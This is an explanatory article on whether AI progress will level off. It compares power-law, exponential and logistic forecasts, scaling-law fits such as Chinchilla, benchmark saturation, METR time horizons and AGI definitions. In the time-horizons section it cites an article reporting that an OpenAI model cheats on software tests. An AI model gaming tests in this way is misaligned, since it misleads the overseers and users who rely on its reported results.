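# Will AI progress level off? Saturation and complexity limits compared with power-law and exponential forecasts

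## What is extrapolated, and the curves used

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Forecasts of whether and when it will arrive mostly rely on extrapolation. A forecaster measures AI systems or the resources that go into them, fits a curve to the measurements, and extends the curve into the future. Most of the data come from large language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it and can now also write software and work through mathematics. People who expect AGI within a few years and people who expect progress to level off often look at the same measurements. They disagree about which curve the measurements follow and how closely the measured quantity relates to general intelligence.

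### From inputs to general intelligence

The usual forecast needs four things to be true.

1. Inputs grow over time. AI companies spend more each year on chips, data and staff. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, has grown about four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research institute RAND.
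2. Inputs lower the loss. Loss is a model's average prediction error on text, the quantity that training reduces. Larger models with more data and more compute reach a lower loss, and a scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts how much lower.
3. Lower loss raises task performance. A model that predicts text better also tends to answer more exam questions correctly and to write more code that works.
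4. Task performance is evidence of general intelligence. Good results on the tasks that researchers happen to test have to mean that the system could do most other intellectual work too.

A limit can arise at any of these links while the others hold. Compute may stop growing because money or electricity runs short, even though more compute would still lower the loss. The loss may approach the irreducible loss, the part of the error that no amount of data or model size removes. Or the loss may keep falling without much improvement on tasks people care about. Systems could also pass every test and still fail at work that the tests leave out. Ramez Naam (2026) makes roughly this argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reading data from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark trends imply.

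Some forecasts skip the intermediate steps and plot task performance directly against the date. This requires no theory of loss, but it implicitly assumes that the inputs behind the trend will keep growing, or that something else will make up for any slowdown in them.

### Six curves

In the table, *y* is the quantity of interest, *t* is time, *x* is an input such as compute, and the other letters are constants that the forecaster fits or assumes.

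| Curve | Formula | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | y = a + b·t | Adds the same amount, b, every year |
| Power law | y = a·x^k | Doubling x multiplies y by 2^k, wherever x starts |
| Exponential | y = a·2^(t/d) | Doubles every d years |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Rises steeply, then levels off at the ceiling K |
| Super-exponential | y = a / (T − t)^k | Each doubling takes less time than the one before |
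| Critical threshold | y = low if x < c, high if x ≥ c | No change until x reaches c, then a jump |

A power law with a negative exponent describes a quantity that falls. Scaling laws model loss this way, as L = E + a·C^(−k), where C is compute and E is the irreducible loss. If y instead grows in proportion to x^k, with k between 0 and 1, each extra unit of x adds less to y than the last, but y has no ceiling and grows for as long as x does. Diminishing returns in a power law therefore don't imply levelling off, although critics of scaling sometimes argue as if they do.

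The logistic curve is the usual model of saturation. It is steepest at the inflection point m, where y is half the ceiling K. Well before m, it is very hard to distinguish from an exponential. Its relative growth rate is r(1 − y/K), so when y is a tenth of K, this rate has fallen by only a tenth from its starting value, and ordinary measurement noise can hide a change of that size.

Super-exponential curves have an odd feature. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into ten years. Nothing physical can do that, so anyone who uses such a curve has to believe that it gives way to some other curve before the date T. (Not every super-exponential formula runs to infinity at a finite date, but the one in the table does.)

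### How a power law in compute becomes an exponential in time

Scaling laws have compute, not time, on the horizontal axis, so forecasters also need an estimate of how compute grows over time to predict a date.

In a made-up example, performance equals the square root of compute, which is a power law with k = 0.5. Compute starts at 1 and quadruples every year. After one year compute is 4 and performance is 2, after two years they are 16 and 4, and after three years 64 and 8. Performance doubles every year, which is exponential growth. In general, if compute multiplies by g each year, performance multiplies by g^k.

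If compute only doubles each year, performance grows by a factor of about 1.41 a year and takes two years to double. If compute stops growing, performance plateaus, but the power law still holds. A plateau over time is therefore weak evidence against a scaling law unless one also knows what happened to the inputs.

The example leaves out better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes them. Its measure of performance is the length of task that a model can complete, and its central equation is:

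growth rate of task length = k × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithms)

Here k is constant only if effective compute and task length are related by a power law. The paper then links progress in algorithms to the compute that researchers have for experiments, and concludes that halving the growth rate of total research compute would halve the growth rate of task length. Past data have looked like a power law over many orders of magnitude, which is a reasonable basis for assuming one, although the law is fitted to the data rather than derived.

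There is also some evidence that compute alone does not set the pace of AI progress. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause and attributed most of the change to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate is rough, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

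### "Linear" depends on the axis

On a graph with ordinary axes, a straight line means that the quantity grows by the same amount each year. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, equal distances on it represent equal multiples (1, 10, 100), so a straight line means exponential growth. If both axes are logarithmic, a straight line means a power law.

METR's plot of task length against release date, the best-known chart in AI forecasting, has a logarithmic vertical axis, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Its points run from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a factor of 1,440. If the same data were plotted on a linear axis, the early models would lie flat along the bottom and the recent ones would shoot upwards, and a reader might conclude that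 something had suddenly changed.

The choice of axis also lets two people describe the same curve in opposite ways. If the loss follows a power law, each further cut of a given proportion requires multiplying compute by the same factor. An optimist can see a straight line on logarithmic axes and call it steady progress, while a sceptic can see the enormous growth in cost with each step and call it a wall. Both are reading the data correctly. Whether the cuts are worth the money depends on how they affect task performance, which the loss curve does not measure.

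### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and results are usually reported as the percentage that a model gets right. No score can pass 100%, so every benchmark curve levels off if models keep improving. On Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a broad set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, and several models had passed 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% that Sarma and colleagues give for human experts. Progress on that test had to slow from then on because of its ceiling, however fast the models were improving. Scores can also overstate ability, because test questions sometimes turn up in the training data and developers may work on the benchmark instead of the skill it is meant to measure.

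A time horizon avoids the 100% problem by measuring in hours. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the example of training a simple classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, which takes a person about 45 minutes. A one-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may need only a few minutes.

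A time horizon is measured in hours, which have no upper limit, so it can grow exponentially for as long as researchers can supply longer tasks. But it doesn't capture the kind of task. Lee notes that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while in most workplaces tasks depend on one another and people may disagree about whether someone has done the job well.

### What counts as AGI

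Shane Legg proposed the term AGI in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had already used it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). It has no settled definition. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Other definitions in their review require matching the best human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks, or automating nearly all AI research.

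*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult instead. It divides cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and adapts human psychological tests for each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with especially poor results on long-term memory storage. By contrast, Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that four academics there have argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here. Whether a system is AGI therefore depends on who is judging. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about capabilities will not settle the disagreement, since people often agree on what a system did but not on whether it counts as AGI.

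The choice of target has a large effect on forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of such gaps to wording and part to the difference between a capability and its use in the economy. Still, 69 years is a large gap between targets that many readers would barely distinguish, so a forecast date means little without a definition of its target.

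### Who disagrees about what

Definitions don't account for all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues, whose review RAND published in April 2026, ask whether more compute and data will carry existing deep learning methods to AGI or whether AGI needs fundamentally new ones. They call this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked it. It maps the debate and adds no new data.)

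The question of whether AI progress will level off includes both whether scaling will keep producing capability gains at the largest scales and whether those gains are the right ones for general intelligence. Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second expects measured capabilities to keep improving without AGI arriving.

Those who think scaling is enough point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that nobody has given a principled reason for them to fail at any particular scale. They add that artificial training data could make up for a shortage of human text, and that tools and step-by-step reasoning could cover other weaknesses. Critics such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, hold that language models lack an internal model of how the world works and cannot plan properly. Some also doubt one of the optimists' fallback arguments,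 that current systems could invent the methods that would replace them.

The case for extending the curves and the case for expecting a limit are both weaker than their supporters tend to suggest. A fitted law describes only the range of data it was fitted to, so the lack of a known reason for it to fail is only modest support for extending it further. But critics rarely say at what level of compute, or on which tasks, their limit should appear, which makes it very hard to test.

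In the review's scheme, people who think current methods suffice expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think scaling also needs targeted design improvements expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning faces fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

Sarma and colleagues also propose testing whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more do well on tasks unlike their training data, on questions of cause and effect, and on long problems with many steps. Lower loss or higher benchmark scores would not settle the dispute, since both camps expect some of each. If performance on the unfamiliar tasks stalled despite a huge increase in compute, the critics' case would be stronger. The test is sensible in outline, but it doesn't specify what result would count as success, and Sarma and colleagues concede that nobody yet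 has a good way to tell real generalisation from clever interpolation between training examples. A middling result would probably not change either camp's view.

### The AAAI survey

The most quoted evidence of expert doubt is a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with the views of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were then describing AGI as close.

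AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. News accounts usually present the result as 76% of 475 researchers. The 76% may be a share of a smaller group, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. Headlines also narrowed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as a judgment on large language models, while the survey asked about current AI approaches in general.

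Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the report, gave Live Science a technical reason for doubt. He said that current methods train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes only from input to output. Such circuits represent many concepts badly and must become enormous to approximate them, so they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. As an example, he cited superhuman Go programs that ordinary players can still beat. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists other concerns from the panel, including long-term planning and the inability to keep learning after training.

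All of this opinion dates from March 2025 or earlier, and systems have advanced a great deal since. Some respondents cited GPT-5's absence as a sign of trouble, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR's estimated time horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), though Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the second estimate. These gains count heavily against the view that progress had already stalled, but less clearly against the 76%. o1 was OpenAI's first "reasoning model", a type that spends extra computing on each answer. A respondent could fairly regard such models either as current approaches scaled up or as the kind of new idea that the sceptics had said was missing.

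## Power laws fitted to training loss

The quantitative case for scaling begins with training loss. Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they want to know beforehand how good it will be and how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more text. Scaling laws started as an answer to that practical problem, and forecasters later took them up as evidence that more compute would keep improving AI. The laws described here cover pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. (Developers then train the model further by trial and reward, and researchers often fit that stage with saturating curves.)

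### How researchers make a scaling law

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over all tokens and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about e^(−2), or 14%.

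The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a series of small models, varying the size of the model and the amount of text and keeping the rest of the recipe consistent.
2. Record the loss of each model.
3. Choose an equation with a few unknown constants that relates loss to size and data.
4. Find the constants that bring the equation closest to the recorded losses.
5. Put the size and data of the planned large model into the equation to get its predicted loss.

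Step 4 has caused a lot of trouble because the error between equation and data has several low points. A program that moves downhill from one starting guess can stop at the wrong one. The usual remedy is to start from thousands of guesses and keep the best result, though a better one may still exist.

### The 2020 laws and their predicted end

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, brought this method to wide attention. Most of them worked at OpenAI. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted one power law for each input that might be holding the model back:

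- L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens
- L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050, where C is training compute, spent as efficiently as possible

The constants N_c, D_c and C_c set the scale and depend on how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. Halving the loss by increasing compute would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

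These equations have no floor, so they imply that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this was impossible, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. They saw no sign of flattening in their data but wrote that it had to come eventually. Their results favoured spending extra compute mostly on bigger models, with N growing as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as about C^0.27. With text growing that slowly, the data law lets the loss fall only as C^(−0.03), while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^(−0.05). The two laws therefore contradict each other beyond roughly 10^24 operations, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that language models of this type might reach their best possible performance around that point.

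This was an early numerical estimate of a ceiling, and it depended heavily on the assumption that data would grow slowly, which turned out to be wrong.

### The Chinchilla equation

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

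- E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the real unpredictability of text.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, with B and β playing the same roles.

The last two terms make up the reducible loss. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so total compute is C ≈ 6ND. To minimize loss at each level of compute, N should grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for N in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion.

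DeepMind researchers tested the advice using the compute budget of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier study's exponent of 0.73 to its learning-rate schedule, which sets how a model's adjustments shrink during training. The earlier study used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it needed to. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* instead attributes much of the gap between the two studies to the earlier one leaving some parameters out of the count and using small models. Simulating the Chinchilla study under those conditions produced an exponent close to the older value.

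With the corrected advice, the predicted collision nearly disappears. If data grow as C^0.5, the older data law lets the loss fall as C^(−0.0475), almost the same rate as in the compute law. This is a rough check because it mixes exponents from two studies, but it suggests that the 2020 ceiling came largely from an allocation rule estimated on small models.

### The re-estimated constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third DeepMind estimate, which fits the full equation. They recovered data on 245 training runs from the file of a published figure by reading each dot's position, which showed model size and compute, and its colour, which showed loss. They excluded five runs that used very little text for their model size and fitted the same equation to the other 240.

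| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The published values fit poorly for two reasons. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The unrounded values remained as comments in the paper's source file, and using them closes most of the gap in fit. The rest of the gap arose because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, so the fitting program, with the team's settings, stopped before it reached the best constants. The team confirmed this.

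One sign of the problem was the original paper's confidence interval for the model-size exponent, which ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would need about 600,000 training runs. The old constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants imply about 20, which agrees with the other two estimates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its advice on dividing compute held up.

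The new constants aren't exact either. The standard error is 0.02 on each exponent and 0.03 on E, while B could plausibly be 50% lower or higher than its estimate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), on the blog Shape of Code, also reported errors in how the replication extracted its data.

### What it costs to halve the reducible loss

If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and training data, both reducible terms shrink as C^(−k), with k = αβ/(α+β). Substituting N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) into A/N^α gives this exponent. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^(1/k) times as much compute.

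- With the original unrounded constants, k = 0.155 and the factor is about 88. The rounded values in the published paper give about 91.
- With the re-estimated constants, k = 0.178 and the factor is about 49. Moving both exponents by one standard error in the same direction changes it to about 40 or 60.

The re-estimated equation gives Chinchilla itself a loss of 1.97, made up of a floor of 1.82 and a reducible part of 0.16 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Training with 49 times the compute would halve the reducible part, lowering the total by 4% to 1.90. Another 49-fold increase, about 2,400 times the original compute in all, would bring it to 1.86. Unlimited compute could lower Chinchilla's original loss by only 8%.

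The fitted law already includes diminishing returns and a floor, so shrinking gains don't count against it, though a loss clearly above the curve would. A 4% change also doesn't necessarily mean a small improvement in what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor is the more meaningful measure, and that a small decrease in it might bring a significant gain in quality.

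If compute keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, a 49-fold increase takes between two and three years, and an 88-fold increase takes from two and a half to just over three years.

### When text runs short

Making a model bigger shrinks only the A/N^α term. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and the re-estimated constants, an infinitely large model would still have a loss of 1.89, so about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss would remain. Loss plotted against compute would level off as if scaling had ended, although the equation would still hold. Kaplan and colleagues described the same effect as overfitting and estimated that an eightfold increase in model size needs about five times as much data.

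The DeepMind runs always used fewer training tokens than the text collection contained, so no model had to go through the collection twice. Counting repeated text in D assumes that a model learns as much from the second pass as from the first, and the original fit provides no evidence for that.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) studied training with limited text. It also refitted the equation to runs on C4, a different collection of web text, and forced the two exponents to be equal. The fit gave an exponent of 0.353 and a floor of 1.87. With these values, halving the reducible loss takes about 51 times the compute, very close to the re-estimated Chinchilla figure. The rate of diminishing returns therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one collection of text.

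### How far the fits extrapolate

The two sets of Chinchilla constants also show why a curve that fits well can extrapolate poorly. Both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which is well inside the range of the runs. For Chinchilla itself they predict 1.92 and 1.97, and with unlimited parameters and tokens they predict 1.69 and 1.82. Until the loss gets close to its floor, a curve that falls slowly toward a low floor looks much like one that falls quickly toward a higher floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, likewise warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponents.

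In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five constants in the standard way to four sets of real training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and runs for Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

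Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's error was between 2% and 180% above the best achievable. Better fitting would not remove all of it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two fits were within 1% of the best possible error, yet they still differed about 75-fold in compute.

These factors of error in compute correspond to much smaller errors in predicted loss, because the curve is so flat. With the re-estimated Chinchilla exponent, 14 times the compute lowers the reducible loss by just over a third. The errors in compute matter more when forecasting a date. If compute grows four- to sixfold a year, a factor of 14 is one and a half to two years of growth, and a factor of 146 is about 2.8 to 3.6 years.

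Narrow fitting ranges make the problem worse. Fitting a power law without a floor amounts to drawing a straight line through the points on logarithmic axes. An error in the middle of the range shifts the line up or down, while an error at either end tilts it, causing a forecast error that grows as the line is extended. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that errors at the ends of the range distort the extrapolation most.

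The choice of equation is also unsettled. The Chinchilla equation adds separate terms for model size and data, so extra data lower the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In the combined equation of 2020, the benefit of data depended on model size. *Skaling* (2026) restores that dependence by raising the sum of the size and data terms to another fitted power, and compares the result with the Chinchilla equation on larger runs excluded from the fit.

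Some extrapolations have nonetheless done well. Delphi is a public series of 88 training runs that all use one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted several methods to the 81 smaller runs, which used at most 3×10^20 operations each, and tested them on the seven larger runs, which used up to 10^23, or 333 times as many.

| Method | Average error on the larger Delphi runs (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Chinchilla equation | 0.149 |
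| Delphi team's own earlier forecast | 0.018 |
| Chinchilla equation corrected by a pretrained statistical model | 0.009 |

An error of 0.149 is nearly as large as Chinchilla's whole reducible loss under the re-estimated constants, though the comparison is loose because the test texts differ. The loss was predictable across a factor of 333, but an ordinary fit of the standard equation missed badly. Even the best method's error grew with distance, from 0.005 at 10^21 operations to 0.032 at 10^23. Delphi was also one of the four sets on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely diverging fits, so one good forecast on these runs doesn't show that the procedure is reliable in general.

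*Predict before you train* (2026) reported a similar result for a model of particle-physics data. It predicted the loss of five larger runs to within 0.66%, though they used up to 113 times the compute of the runs used for the fit. But percentage error in total loss is a lenient measure. At Chinchilla's scale, a 1% error in total loss would equal about an eighth of the reducible loss.

None of these tests comes near the scale of the largest commercial runs. Delphi's largest run used about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute, and if training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year, leading runs would now be hundreds of times larger than Chinchilla's. The open experiments don't show whether the law still holds at that scale. To settle this publicly, a laboratory would have to publish its fitted curve before such a run and the measured loss afterwards.

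### Curves that bend

A single power law can't change slope on logarithmic axes, apart from flattening towards its floor. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation that can. With one bend it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is the input that grows, and a is the limit that y approaches if improvement continues. The constant b sets the height of the curve. Well below x = d, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. The exponent changes to c₀ + c₁ well above d, and f sets how gradual this change is. Each further bend adds another factor with three constants.

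Improvement speeds up after the bend if c₁ is positive and slows if it is negative. If c₁ equals −c₀, the curve goes flat, so the equation can describe a plateau at a level that no one would have expected from earlier estimates of the floor. With suitable constants, it can also describe double descent, in which performance worsens with scale for a while before improving again.

Caballero and colleagues compared their broken power law with four simpler equations by fitting each to smaller runs and testing it on larger ones. Their equation extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that a simple power law was slightly better than the broken form at predicting task accuracy in runs up to 6.7 times larger than those used for fitting.

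As Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough bends, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. In most of their plots, the fitted points also already included the region around a bend. A bend far beyond the data has almost no effect on the fitted points. With f = 0.5 and all the data at less than a hundredth of d, the bracketed factor differs from 1 by less than 0.01% for any plausible c₁, much less than the noise in a training run. No fit to the existing runs can rule out a bend just past the largest one, whether a sceptic expects it to slow progress or an optimist expects it to speed progress up.

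*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues against reporting a single best curve and uses a Bayesian method to produce a range of possible continuations. The range represents the uncertainty better than a single curve does, but it still depends on prior assumptions about which bends in the curve are likely.

### Why power laws appear, and when they would end

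A good theory would give the conditions under which the power law stops holding, but researchers have not yet agreed on one. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls it unclear why cross-entropy loss follows a power law. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe two candidate mechanisms, one involving model size and one involving data.

The theory about model size treats learning as a matter of resolution. Suppose that the inputs vary in d independent ways and that the right output changes smoothly with them. A model in effect divides the space of inputs into K cells and uses a simple approximation in each. Halving the width of the cells in d directions takes 2^d times as many, so the width shrinks as K^(−1/d). If s measures how smooth the target is, the error within a cell is at most proportional to the width raised to the power s. If K grows in proportion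 to the number of parameters, the bound on the error falls as N^(−s/d). For d = 10 and s = 2, halving it takes 2^5, or 32, times as many parameters. (The loss can fall faster than this bound. For squared error, the exponent doubles.)

On this account, the power law continues as long as finer cells reveal more structure and extra parameters provide more cells, and it ends at the irreducible loss. It could bend earlier if the fine detail of language differs in dimension or smoothness from the coarse detail, or if training stops turning extra parameters into usable cells.

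The theory about data attributes the remaining loss to patterns too rare for the model to have learned. Suppose the useful patterns in text are ranked from most common to rarest, the pattern at rank r appears with a probability proportional to r^(−u), and not knowing it adds a loss proportional to r^(−v). After D samples, a model that learns each pattern the first time it appears will have learned most patterns up to a rank proportional to D^(1/u). The loss from the patterns beyond that rank falls as D^(−(v−1)/u). If u and v are both 1.5, the loss falls as D^(−1/3), so eight times as much data extends the known ranks fourfold and halves the remaining loss.

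This power law lasts only while rarer useful patterns remain. If their number is finite, Zhao and Ren show that the remaining loss eventually falls exponentially towards zero. In their simplified version, where the model knows every pattern up to a cutoff and none beyond it, the total loss follows an ordinary power law towards a floor, but stops above it when the patterns run out. A forecaster who fitted the curve before that point would set the floor too low and could not detect the error from the data.

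Both theories make strong simplifications, such as assuming that a model learns a pattern from a single example. Predicting the exponents for language would also require independent measurements of d and s, or of u and v. A good power-law fit can't distinguish between the theories, particularly since power laws also appear in data that have nothing to do with language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained models to predict random walks, which are sequences of random steps through a network of points, and power laws fitted the results nearly as well as they did for natural language. For loss against the amount of data, exponential curves had squared errors 50 to 100 times larger than power laws in every case, so these experiments showed no sign that the patterns were running out.

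## From training loss to task performance

The loss equations predict how well a model will guess the next token, but forecasting general intelligence requires predicting which tasks the model can do. When loss falls smoothly, task results can follow an S-curve, jump suddenly or grow exponentially, depending largely on how the tasks are scored.

### One fall in loss, several curves

Some tasks have an answer of n tokens that must all be right. If a model gets each token right with the same probability p, independently of the others, and its loss on each is ℓ, then p = e^(−ℓ) and the chance of getting the whole answer right is e^(−nℓ). In the made-up example below, the loss halves with each row.

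| Loss per answer token | One token right | Ten tokens all right | Length completed half the time (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 20% | under 0.01% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 2% | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 14 |
| 0.025 | 98% | 78% | 28 |
| 0.0125 | 99% | 88% | 55 |

All three columns describe the same model improving at the same steady rate. The score on single tokens rises quickly and then flattens. The score on ten-token answers stays close to zero for three rows, then climbs steeply and flattens. The length that the model completes half the time doubles in every row, which would be exponential growth if each halving of the loss took the same amount of time.

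The loss in this example can approach zero because the task has one right answer, whereas the loss on ordinary text has a floor above zero. Total loss may therefore fall by only a few per cent while the loss on the tokens that determine success on a task falls by a much larger proportion.

### Scores that stop at 100%

Scores that level off near a benchmark's 100% limit are not evidence of a ceiling on ability. How steeply scores rise before that point depends partly on the choice of questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them in a short time. If their difficulty varies widely, the same rise takes years.

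FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of advanced mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The tests differed slightly, as the first score was based on the original 50 problems and the second on 43 from a corrected set. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys can create a false ceiling below 100%, but correcting them can hardly explain a rise this large.

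Any later results on Tier 4 will lie close to a flat line. Fitting a logistic curve to them would give a very precise estimate of the ceiling, but that ceiling would be the test's maximum score rather than a limit on AI progress.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, have risen even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published the scores in 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best model scored 0.5% in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. That harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 63% as the comparable figure, but plotting 99.9% instead would make the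 benchmark look already saturated.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A score near zero is about as uninformative as a score near 100%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results. The paper plots published results for several model families against training compute. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2×10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, improving sharply at about 10^23.

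Some techniques followed this pattern too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10^23 operations. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower such thresholds.

A language test called Word in Context is an instructive case for forecasters. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on the standard version of the test. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame and proposed a different kind of model. PaLM, a later Google model trained with about 2.5×10^24 operations, then beat chance without that redesign. Flat performance across the whole range of existing models had looked like a limit of the method, but more scale was enough to improve it. However, the largest models of the time still performed at chance level on dozens of other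 tasks, and nothing in the data indicated which of these would also improve with scale.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of metric. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump sharply, while the loss or the probability of each token improves smoothly and predictably. The ten-token column in the table above shows how this can happen. Token edit distance is a smoother metric because it gives partial credit, counting how many tokens must change to make the answer right.

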